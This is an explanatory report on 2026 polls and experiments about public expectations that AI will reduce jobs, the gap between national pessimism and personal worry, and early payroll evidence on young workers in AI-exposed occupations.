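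"Fewer jobs" was apparently the most common answer in 34 of the 37 countries. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was more common. Nigeria was effectively tied, with 27% expecting more jobs and 26% expecting fewer.

Much of the gap between the United States and the rest of the world comes from greater uncertainty elsewhere rather than greater optimism. The median share who were unsure was 25%, compared with 14% in the United States, and the median share who expected more jobs was only 9%. Without the unsure respondents, the share expecting fewer jobs is about 68% for the median figures and 83% for the United States, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to about 15. This calculation is rough because the median for each answer may come from a different country.

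TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries are more pessimistic because they expect AI to take mainly white-collar jobs. That is plausible, but uncertainty also seems to explain some of the differences within countries. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, and much of that gap came from poorer and less-educated people being unsure more often.

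Language or culture may also matter. In a YouGov survey of nine countries, majorities in most of them thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. People in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in the Western European countries it covered. But a shared English-language culture can't explain why South Korea is level with Australia at the top of Pew's list.

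South Korea is also the clearest example of a country where people expect fewer jobs but aren't especially worried about AI. In a 25-country survey in 2025, Pew Research Center found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share in the survey, compared with about half of Americans. A year later, South Koreans were at least as likely as Americans to expect fewer jobs. Their feelings about AI may have changed in between, and daily life covers much more than work. Perhaps the prospect of fewer jobs is also less alarming in a country whose working-age population is shrinking.

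## Why fewer people fear for their own job

Many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but are not especially worried about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own job.

Workers answered both questions, while retired people, students and the unemployed answered only the one about the country. That doesn't explain the gap, because workers were just as pessimistic about the country as everyone else. If about 70% of workers expected fewer opportunities, then between 40% and 69% of workers expected fewer jobs in the country but had little or no concern about their own. The exact share is unknown because the Quinnipiac University Poll did not publish how answers to the two questions overlapped.

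### How the gap differs between groups

| Group | Expect fewer jobs in the country | Worry about own job (workers only) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Gen Z | 81% | 26% | 55 |
| Millennials | 71% | 34% | 37 |
| Gen X | 67% | 25% | 42 |
| Baby Boomers | 66% | 35% | 31 |
| Women | 74% | 39% | 35 |
| Men | 65% | 23% | 42 |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| Independents | 73% | 34% | 39 |
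| Republicans | 61% | 26% | 35 |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% | 51 |
| Four-year degree | 73% | 30% | 43 |
| No four-year degree | 68% | 30% | 38 |

The gap between expecting fewer jobs nationally and fearing for one's own job is widest in Gen Z, the generation most pessimistic about jobs in the country. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs, but the two parties hardly differed in how much they worried about their own. White-collar workers were about as likely as blue-collar workers to expect fewer jobs, though the shares worried about their own jobs differed by 10 points.

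Many of the differences in how much groups worry about their own jobs could be due to chance because the groups are small. Only 800 workers answered the question, and perhaps 125 of them were Gen Z. The 26% figure for Gen Z would then have a margin of error of about 9 points, so young workers may worry as much as millennials do. The difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers is only slightly larger than its margin of error of almost 9 points.

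The 16-point difference between women and men is more certain, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Type of job explains only a little of it. Women were more likely than men to call their job white-collar (47% against 32%) or to say it was neither white-collar nor blue-collar. Workers in that last category must have been the most worried, at about 37%, for the overall figure to reach 30%. But if women and men with the same type of job worried equally, the difference would be only about 3 points.

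### What other polls find

Other polls on the subject have produced figures between 6% and 53%. The lowest is from Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), conducted for a progressive policy group, and the highest is from Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Two Gallup surveys fall in between, reported in Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) and Makridis' *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*. The remaining two figures are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a HarrisX poll reported in Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026).

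| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | June | Workers | AI will replace my job | 6% |
| Gallup workforce panel (Makridis) | January–March | Workers | Technology is somewhat or very likely to eliminate my job within five years | 19% |
| Gallup telephone poll (Saad) | August | Workers | Worried that technology will make my job obsolete | 27% |
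| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | Workers | Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 30% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Workers | Worried that AI could cost me my job or some of my hours | 41% |
| HarrisX (Axios) | January | Workers earning under $50,000 | I could lose my job to AI | 49% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (Reuters) | June | All adults | Worried that AI could put me or someone in my household out of work | 53% |

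Gallup's August poll is the closest to Quinnipiac's in method and result. Both used random telephone numbers, but Gallup asked about technology of any kind and, in its 2023 wording, about "the near future". It found that 27% of US workers worried about losing their jobs to technology, the highest share since Gallup began asking in 2017, when it was 13%, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026).

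The share rose seven points in a year. Gallup (2026) interviewed only 507 workers, with a margin of error of up to 6 points, so a change of that size between two such polls is about the most that chance could produce. Quinnipiac's larger sample also showed a rise, from 21% to 30%, which makes Gallup's easier to believe.

Fewer workers think they will probably lose their jobs than say they are worried about it. Makridis reports that in most rounds of Gallup's panel survey, only 3% to 4% called the elimination of their job very likely. Ipsos used even stronger wording, with an answer saying that AI "will" replace the worker's job. Thirty-four percent instead said AI was unlikely to replace their job but would improve it, 24% thought it would make the job worse without replacing it, and 34% expected no effect.

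The higher figures come from questions that are easier to agree with. The Annenberg poll asked about reduced hours as well as job loss, and 29% of all adults were worried, or about 41% of workers once the 30% of adults who weren't working are excluded. HarrisX asked low-paid workers whether they "could" lose their job to AI, and 49% thought so. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% of workers in households with incomes under $50,000 were concerned.

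Asking about the whole household makes a big difference. If a person has a 30% chance of fearing for any one worker's job, and these fears are independent, then someone in a two-worker household has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) of fearing for at least one job. That is close to the 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. In practice the fears are probably correlated, and many households have one worker or none, so the household wording explains much, but not all, of the difference. It may also explain why the poll found about the same level of worry among men and women, since couples were answering about the same jobs.

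Quinnipiac found little difference between the parties in worry about one's own job, but other polls found Democrats more worried than Republicans. Among workers in the Annenberg poll, about 48% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were worried. The Reuters/Ipsos figures were 61% and 47%, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They'll Lose Their Jobs To AI*. Some of the disagreement may come from how pollsters define the parties. Annenberg counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. Quinnipiac counts independents separately, and its independents were more worried than either party.

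### The other 70%

The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a news service's report on its own survey, seems to contradict all of these figures. It reported that 70% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs. The survey covered 2,585 registered voters from 1 to 4 June and didn't limit the question to people with jobs.

Concern was slightly above average among people aged 65 and over, at 72%. But in the Annenberg poll, 73% of people that age were not working, so at most about 27% could have been worried about their own job. At least 45 of the 72 percentage points must therefore represent concern about other people's jobs.

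The article doesn't give the exact wording of the question. But it describes the older voters as concerned about their own jobs "or those of others in the community", and its chart is titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers". The question was probably about workers in general, in which case the article's 70% doesn't measure worry about one's own job. It also doesn't confirm Quinnipiac's 70%, which is the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs, not the share who are concerned.

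### Are the two beliefs contradictory?

Suppose everyone in an economy of 100 workers expects AI to eliminate eight jobs and create none. All 100 can correctly tell a pollster that AI will lead to a decrease in jobs. If nobody knows which jobs will go, each worker has an 8% risk of losing theirs, and many people wouldn't describe themselves as concerned about a risk that size. Without anyone being mistaken, the poll could find that 100% expect fewer jobs and almost nobody is worried about their own.

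The risk is unlikely to be the same for everyone. If all eight lost jobs are in one office of 20 people, each person there has a 40% risk and the other 80 workers have none. In the same poll, 100% might then expect fewer jobs while 20% worry about their own.

In both versions, the average worker's risk is 8%, the same as the share of jobs that will go. For workers' beliefs to be consistent, their average estimate of their own risk has to match the share of jobs they expect to disappear. New jobs complicate this a little, because if AI eliminates 15 of 100 jobs and creates seven, the net loss is eight but the average risk is 15%. It would be a contradiction if workers expected half of all jobs to disappear but put their own risk at 8% on average. Quinnipiac didn't ask for either number, so its 70% and 30% can't contradict each other.

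Gallup's panel survey comes closer to measuring how workers see their own risk. Suppose that 4% of workers answer "very likely" and mean a 90% chance of losing the job over the five years, while 15% answer "somewhat likely" and mean 60%. Even if everyone else puts the risk at zero, the average is almost 13%, or about one job in eight. The percentages are guesses, but they suggest that workers' views of their own jobs are consistent with a substantial fall in employment.

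### What could explain the gap

People may expect employers to cut jobs mainly by hiring less rather than by laying people off. If ten of a company's 100 workers retire or resign and it replaces only two of them, eight jobs disappear without anyone being laid off.

This would explain the wide gap in Gen Z, because the 81% includes students and job seekers, while the 26% covers only people who already have a job. The Annenberg polls show a similar pattern. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group about jobs nationally, with 69% expecting AI to have a negative effect over the next 10 years, compared with 58% of all adults. But only about a third of workers under 30 were worried about their own job or hours, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49.

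Other polls also suggest that people worry about job openings. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports growing concern that people who want work can't find it. In a Gallup survey reported in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026), only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the reason. However, a lack of openings doesn't explain why white-collar workers worry more than blue-collar workers.

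People may also have been thinking of different periods when they answered Quinnipiac's two questions, such as the distant future for the country and the next year or two for themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about a 20-year period, and many of today's workers will have retired by the end of it.

If retirement were an important reason not to worry, older workers would be less worried than younger ones. In Gallup's August poll, about one in five workers aged 45 and over were worried, compared with more than a third of younger workers. In Quinnipiac's survey, however, employed baby boomers were at least as worried as any other generation. There were probably too few of them for that result to mean much, so being closer to retirement remains a plausible part of the explanation.

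Another possible explanation is that people know their own work well but have only a rough idea of what others do. An electrician can be confident that software won't rewire a house and still expect it to replace many accountants. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* quotes voters who reason this way, including one who wrote that "AI will never turn a wrench." In Quinnipiac's poll, 18% of blue-collar workers used AI to help with their job, compared with 49% of white-collar workers.

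Makridis provides better evidence that workers judge the risk by their own tasks. Gallup matched its survey answers to a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks a generative AI model can do at least as well as a person. People in occupations with more of these tasks were more likely to fear for their jobs, and the difference began to widen in early 2026.

Using AI at work doesn't seem to reassure people. Workers who used it at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or year to say they were very likely to lose their job. The Annenberg poll found no clear link between AI use and worry, but its question also covered use outside work.

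Workers can also judge their own employer in a way they can't judge millions of others. Those who strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to AI.

People have to rely mostly on the news to judge what is happening to jobs in the rest of the country. News outlets give a lot of coverage to a large company that cuts thousands of jobs and mentions AI, but none to one that keeps its staff. Reuters notes that its June poll followed a wave of AI-related job cuts at major companies. National news reaches people in all kinds of work, which could be why white-collar and blue-collar workers have such similar expectations for the country. But none of these polls compared people who follow the news closely with people who don't, so this explanation is mostly conjecture.

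People may also underestimate their own risk. The psychologist Neil Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism in a 1980 study of 258 college students, who compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events, which included being fired from a job, less likely. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's release, Tamilla Triantoro similarly suggests that people find it easier to predict a worse job market than to imagine it hurting them.

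A group's average risk can't be below average, so at least some of Weinstein's students must have been wrong. But most members of a group can have a below-average risk if a few have a very high one. In the office example, 80 of the 100 workers would be right to say they are safer than average. So the fact that most workers feel safe is not evidence of unrealistic optimism.

People in the Ipsos survey were more pessimistic the further a question was from their own job. Six percent of workers said AI would replace their job, 28% of respondents thought it was having a negative effect on their line of work, and 67% thought it would make things worse for workers across the economy by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people. The questions are too different for a precise comparison. Optimism, news coverage or knowledge of one's own tasks could each explain the pattern.

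The best-supported explanations are fewer openings and workers' knowledge of their own tasks, because each explains a difference between groups that the other doesn't. Optimism may well contribute, but these polls contain no direct evidence of it. A moderate fall in the number of jobs leaves most workers at low risk, so much of the gap may not need a psychological explanation.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

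A better survey would ask the same workers to estimate how many of every 100 jobs in the country AI will eliminate in the next five years, how many of every 100 in their own occupation it will eliminate, and how likely it is to eliminate their own job. Using the same period for all three questions would show how much of the gap comes from different time horizons.

Workers who rated the risk of job loss as high for the country but low for their occupation and themselves would probably be relying on what they know about their work. If they rated it high for their occupation too, but low for themselves, the likely reasons would be optimism or trust in their employer. Separate questions about layoffs and unfilled vacancies would show whether people mainly expect fewer openings. To test the effect of news, pollsters could interview the same people before and after widely reported layoffs and see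 whether their expectations for the country changed more than their worry about themselves.

Gallup interviews members of its panel repeatedly, so researchers could eventually test whether workers' optimism is unrealistic. They would check whether people who considered their jobs safe lost them more often than they had predicted.

Ipsos may already have some useful answers. In June, it also asked workers how likely they were to be laid off in the next three months, how much they worried about finding a new job if they needed one, and whether they feared that the jobs they were qualified for would no longer exist in five to ten years. Ipsos held the results of all three questions for future release.

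## What experiments show about fear of automation

Polls can identify which workers are worried about their jobs, but not what causes the worry or how it affects their behavior. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) surveyed 4,284 American workers. Those who saw no chance of losing their job to automation within ten years favored an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing it favored about 33%. Fear may make people want a bigger welfare state. But workers who find it hard to learn new skills might both fear automation more and want more government support, in which case calming their fears wouldn't change their views on tax.

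A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different information or wording, so that researchers can attribute differences in their answers to it. If researchers randomly choose who reads a forecast about AI, the people who read it and those who don't will be about equally old, skilled and anxious to begin with. Researchers can then see whether the forecast changed people's beliefs, and whether it also changed their plans or political views. Changes in plans or political views are harder to interpret, because a text about automation might affect someone's plans without changing their beliefs about it, for instance by reminding them that training courses exist.

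### Beliefs about the country

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested whether reassuring research makes people less pessimistic. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany, aged 18 to 55, who had a job or were looking for one. One randomly chosen group read a text saying that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make companies more competitive. The text cited a study of 17 rich countries in which robots had not significantly reduced overall employment. The control group read no such text.

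The text reduced people's worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). This is a small effect. If opinions follow a bell curve, it would lower Quinnipiac's 70% to about 65%. On the same assumption, the earlier rise from 56% to 70% was about 0.37 standard deviations. One short text therefore moved opinion about 40% as far as eleven months of real events did, though people answered the next questions only a few minutes after reading it.

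The change came from people who were pessimistic or neutral about technology at the start, which suggests that many of them had not heard the evidence. Another randomly chosen group read that robots had reduced the share of work going to low-skilled workers. Reading this had little effect, probably because most people already believed it.

People who read the reassuring text were slightly less worried about their own jobs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the control group, worry about unemployment in general was almost unrelated to worry about one's own job (the correlation was below 0.1, where 1 is a perfect relationship). If the link is as weak among the workers in Quinnipiac's poll, just under half of them expect fewer jobs in the country but have little or no concern about their own.

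Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found a similar separation in a larger and more recent experiment. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three randomly assigned groups read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, and a fourth read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions. When explaining whether politicians should act, people who read it were 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses. But the groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years.

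A weakness of this experiment is that each statement combined a forecast with a promise. The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, and that promise could have reassured readers about their own jobs while the forecast alarmed them.

Forecasts of when AI will take jobs also seem to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, which ScienceBlog dates to March 2024. They gave some participants a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but they did not meaningfully change their views on when the losses would happen (UC Merced, 2025).

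If Quinnipiac's figure rose because people came to expect job losses sooner, it probably took something more persuasive than a forecast.

### Beliefs about one's own job

Workers respond more clearly to information about their own occupation. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022. They asked each person what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation a machine could do. They then told a randomly chosen group the figure from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, whose experts had judged whether existing technology could do each task. The figure was 0% for social workers and 100% for administrative employees.

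About two-thirds of the workers underestimated the share of their occupation's tasks that machines could do. In occupations where that share was at least half, the median guess was 30% and the institute's median figure was 75%. In the other occupations, the median guess was 20% and the institute's median figure was 25%. Learning the institute's figure increased workers' concern about their professional future by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. The increase was 0.16 standard deviations in the more automatable occupations, with no clear effect in the others.

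This is closer to evidence of unrealistic optimism than anything in the polls, but it isn't conclusive. The institute's figures assume workers spend equal time on every core task. A clerk who spends most of the day on the one task a computer can't do would be right to guess low. And an employer may keep a worker even if a machine could do most of that worker's tasks.

Arntz and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that workers worry too much. Just over a quarter of their respondents were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed within five years, a larger share than researchers considered at high risk of replacement. But people can be concerned about a risk without overestimating it. When asked about tasks instead, fewer than 10% of respondents thought machines could do 70% or more of their work within ten years, which is in line with those researchers'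 estimates. So neither experiment gives a good reason to think that workers in general misjudge their risk of job loss.

### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, compared how people react to workers being replaced by robots and by other people. Participants tended to prefer that a human take over someone else's job but that a robot take over their own.

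The researchers attribute the reversal to what they call self-threat, or damage to a person's sense of their own worth. An accountant whose company replaces them with a new colleague may take this as a judgment that the colleague is better at the job. Losing the job to software does less damage, because few people measure their worth against a machine. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* adds that self-threat matters more when the job is one's own. Someone thinking about a stranger's job doesn't feel it, and presumably just prefers that a human still earn the salary.

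People did, however, think that losing their job to a robot was worse for their economic future than losing it to another person. An accountant who loses a job to a colleague can look for the same work elsewhere, but if software can do the work, other employers may not need an accountant either. The Rotterdam School of Management explains that people see a robot's advantage over them as possibly permanent. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concludes in a release from the Technical University of Munich (2019) that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

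These results are a reason to treat the expectation of fewer jobs (70% in the Quinnipiac survey) and worry about one's own job (30%) as different attitudes. Worry about one's own job also involves self-worth and income. People rank robots and human replacements in a different order for their own jobs than for jobs in general, which they shouldn't do if the worry were just a weaker version of the general expectation.

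But the reversal can't explain why one figure is so much higher than the other, because Granulo and colleagues compared two ways of losing a job, not how likely people thought either one was. The reversal could raise or lower workers' worry about their own jobs. Workers may be calmer about AI because losing a job to a machine is less humiliating than losing it to a person. However, Quinnipiac asked whether AI might make their job "obsolete", which draws attention to the economic threat, and people find machines more frightening than human rivals when they focus on that threat.

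### What people do when their beliefs change

The experiments disagree about whether new information about automation leads workers to make plans or to demand more from the government.

| Experiment | Where and when | Workers' plans | Political demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues | US and Germany, 2019 | No average effect on willingness to train, change occupation or accept lower pay | No average effect |
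| Lergetporer and colleagues | Germany, 2022 | Stated likelihood of further training up 2.3 points, of retraining for another occupation up 3.4 | No effect on support for compulsory training |
| Golin and Rauh | US, published 2022 | No effect on retraining or changing occupation, but more interest in joining a union | Higher preferred taxes and basic income |
| Menon and Zhang | US, 2024 | – | No meaningful effect on support for retraining or basic income |
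| Battiston and colleagues | US, Germany and Italy, 2024 | – | Support for government action up 6.7 points after the pessimistic statement and down 2.6 after the optimistic one |

The German and American results on retraining conflict, perhaps because the workers got different information. Golin and Rauh told people about the risk of losing their whole job, while Lergetporer and colleagues told them how many of their tasks a machine could do. A worker who expects to lose some tasks can take a course to get better at the others. In the German control group, interest in further training was highest among workers who thought machines could do about half of their occupation's tasks, and lower among those who gave higher figures. This difference in information doesn't explain why the American workers were no more willing to retrain for a different occupation.

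Another possible reason is cost. Since 2020, Germany's Federal Employment Agency has been able to pay up to the full cost of courses longer than 120 hours, depending on company size. Neither team tried both kinds of information in the same country, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

The German workers' plans may not have led to much action. Lergetporer and colleagues asked about training within minutes of giving the information, and did not check whether anyone enrolled. At the end of the survey, they offered everyone more information about courses and funding. About 39% accepted, and workers were no more likely to accept if they had been told how automatable their occupation was. The extra willingness to retrain also did not lead workers to choose occupations that were harder to automate.

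Battiston and colleagues could compare intentions with actions because they invited people to sign one of three real petitions about AI and automation on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Some of the others may have lost interest because the link came at the end of the survey. Still, a training course takes far more effort than signing a petition, so the gap between intention and action could well be larger for training.

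Golin and Rauh found the strongest political effects. They told half their participants a probability of job loss for their occupation and compared it with each person's own estimate. Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 percentage points above their own wanted an average tax rate 4 points higher and more than doubled the basic income payment they favored.

These effects probably apply to few workers. A figure can be 50 points above someone's own estimate only if it is at least 50%, and participants estimated their own risk at 35% on average. Golin and Rauh also based the figures on other workers' fears in a 2020 survey, not on a forecast, although they told some participants that the number came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford. The figures changed participants' beliefs, but the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a well-founded forecast.

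The experiment also suggests that the correlation between fear and preferred taxes overstates the effect of fear. If the preferred rate rises steadily from 15% among workers with no fear of losing their job to 33% among those certain they will lose it, a 50-to-100-point difference in fear corresponds to a 9-to-18-point difference in the preferred rate, but the experimental effect was only 4 points. Workers may have only partly believed the figure, or much of the correlation may have come from other differences between fearful and unafraid workers.

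Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarizes three earlier experiments in which Baobao Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. They became no less opposed to globalization and no more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a bigger risk to jobs. Golin and Rauh note that Zhang's participants updated their beliefs about automation, but consider the policy results inconclusive.

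Menon and Zhang's later result is weaker evidence that fear has no political effect, because their forecasts hardly changed how soon people expected job losses. The experiment therefore can't show what people would demand if they believed mass job losses were two years away.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the forecast affected support for specific policies less than support for government action in general. Support for redistribution, regulation and education rose by similar amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Reading about the subject, or hearing a politician promise to do something, may have mattered more than the forecast. Support for a robot tax, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced ones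 reduced willingness by about 3 points.

Workers who fear automation may be more interested in slowing technology than in compensation. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* similarly reports that concerned workers favored slowing innovation but showed little sign of wanting more compensation.

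In a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* also found that people who saw AI as a threat preferred delaying job losses to helping workers adapt. That survey was not an experiment, so seeing AI as a threat may not have caused the preference. Golin and Rauh's results on taxes and basic income don't fit this pattern, but theirs is the only experiment here that gave workers a numerical estimate of their own occupation's risk of job loss.

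### Whether the effects last

The researchers who checked for lasting effects found no clear evidence of them. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, and the groups no longer clearly differed in their support for government action. Differences as large as the ones they found would arise by chance about 80% of the time. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, so participants had other political news to think about.

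Arntz and colleagues contacted their American participants after four weeks, and 2,225 answered. Those who had read the reassuring text had not returned to their earlier level of worry. But something else seems to have influenced the control group in the meantime, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the text's effect had lasted.

Although the effects of reading a researcher's text once are short-lived, public opinion may not soon return to where it was in 2025, because people may hear about AI and jobs every week.

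### Whether the results apply to Americans in 2026

Many of these experiments are about robots or automation in general, and only those by Battiston, Menon and Anelli and their co-authors are more recent than ChatGPT. The difference between robots and AI may not matter much for general expectations. In Battiston's control group, 61% expected industrial robots to reduce the number of jobs and 66% expected AI to. The political statements also had similar effects in the United States, Germany and Italy, so results from abroad are probably a reasonable guide to how Americans respond to such statements.

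The reassuring text from 2019 would probably persuade fewer Americans now. It relied on a study of robots, and readers could reasonably object that such a study is weak evidence about software that writes reports and computer code. Arntz and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that the effects of tools like ChatGPT were still largely unknown.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers thought they had a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Each additional ten hours of use per week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among workers with similar occupations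 and backgrounds.

This was not an experiment, and frightened workers may use AI more to keep up. But if using AI makes people worry, many Americans have already learned from experience what the German workers learned from a survey. Telling them what percentage of their tasks a machine can do might have less effect than it did in 2022.

The reversal that Granulo and colleagues found could also be weaker for today's AI. A program that writes and argues in fluent English is more like a human rival than a factory robot is, so people may be more likely to compare themselves with it, and losing a job to it might hurt their self-worth more. The researchers' comparison did not cover workers who lose their jobs to a colleague who uses AI to do the work of two people.

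## What employment records and workers' reports show so far

US employment barely changed in November 2026, falling by 6,000 jobs after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The November figure is a first estimate and may change, since the Bureau has just lowered its September figure from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. The unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. These figures don't look much like the loss of job opportunities that 70% of adults told Quinnipiac they expected.

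But the job market is weaker than the unemployment rate suggests. The Bureau calculates that rate from a survey of households. In that survey, the number of people with a job fell by about 120,000 over the year, while the population aged 16 and over grew by more than a million. Unemployment fell because about a million fewer people were working or looking for work. However, the Bureau's separate survey of employers found that they had added about 800,000 jobs over roughly the same period. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists found the November figures confusing.

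### Why totals can hide losses

National employment can hold steady even when one group of workers is doing badly. Economists who study AI therefore look at exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, where AI could do or assist with a large share of the tasks. If AI is eliminating jobs, the losses should appear there first.

Even large losses among young workers in the occupations more exposed to AI would barely change total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in one large set of payroll records when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). About 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations, so this group made up 4.2% of all workers in the records. If 11% of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by less than half a percent, or about as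 many jobs as US employers added in the past year.

The published unemployment rate for college graduates has a similar limitation. It covers only people aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most people who have just graduated. The rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year, which is surprising if AI threatens office work.

### Payroll records of young workers

The 11% loss comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how well language models were rated to handle each occupation's tasks.

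Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%, compared with 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

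Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and 16%, and the 16% figure still appears in surveys of the research such as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Both figures were calculated differently, with an adjustment for each firm's overall hiring, so the rise from 16% to 19% doesn't measure how much the gap has grown.

Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both kinds of occupation, and the drop was at least as large in the exposed ones. This fits with people expecting fewer openings more than they expect to be laid off. The study found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

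Some evidence suggests that AI is responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. For young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, the decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude the most, at about 19%. But those states could differ from others in many ways, including how many technology firms they have.

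The records may also help explain why women were much more worried than men about their own jobs in Quinnipiac's poll. Women work in occupations more exposed to AI than men do at every age, and employment fell more steeply among young women than among young men. The split between white-collar and blue-collar jobs accounted for little of the difference, but that split is a much cruder measure than exposure.

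### Education, earlier trends and national data

Occupations exposed to AI employ more college graduates, so something else that hurt young graduates could look like an effect of AI. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them. They used two sets of firms, one with data going back to 2018 and the other to 2021.

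| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap for ages 22–25, firms since 2018 | Gap for ages 22–25, firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates or remote work changes the gap little, but adjusting for education cuts it by half or more and makes the estimates less certain. In the longer-running set of firms, the adjusted gap is 9.1 points with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be anything from zero to slightly more than the unadjusted figure.

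However, adjusting for education could hide a real effect of AI. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so education may be the reason some jobs are exposed. Education and exposure are also hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. But even among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young people fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which a weak job market for graduates can't explain.

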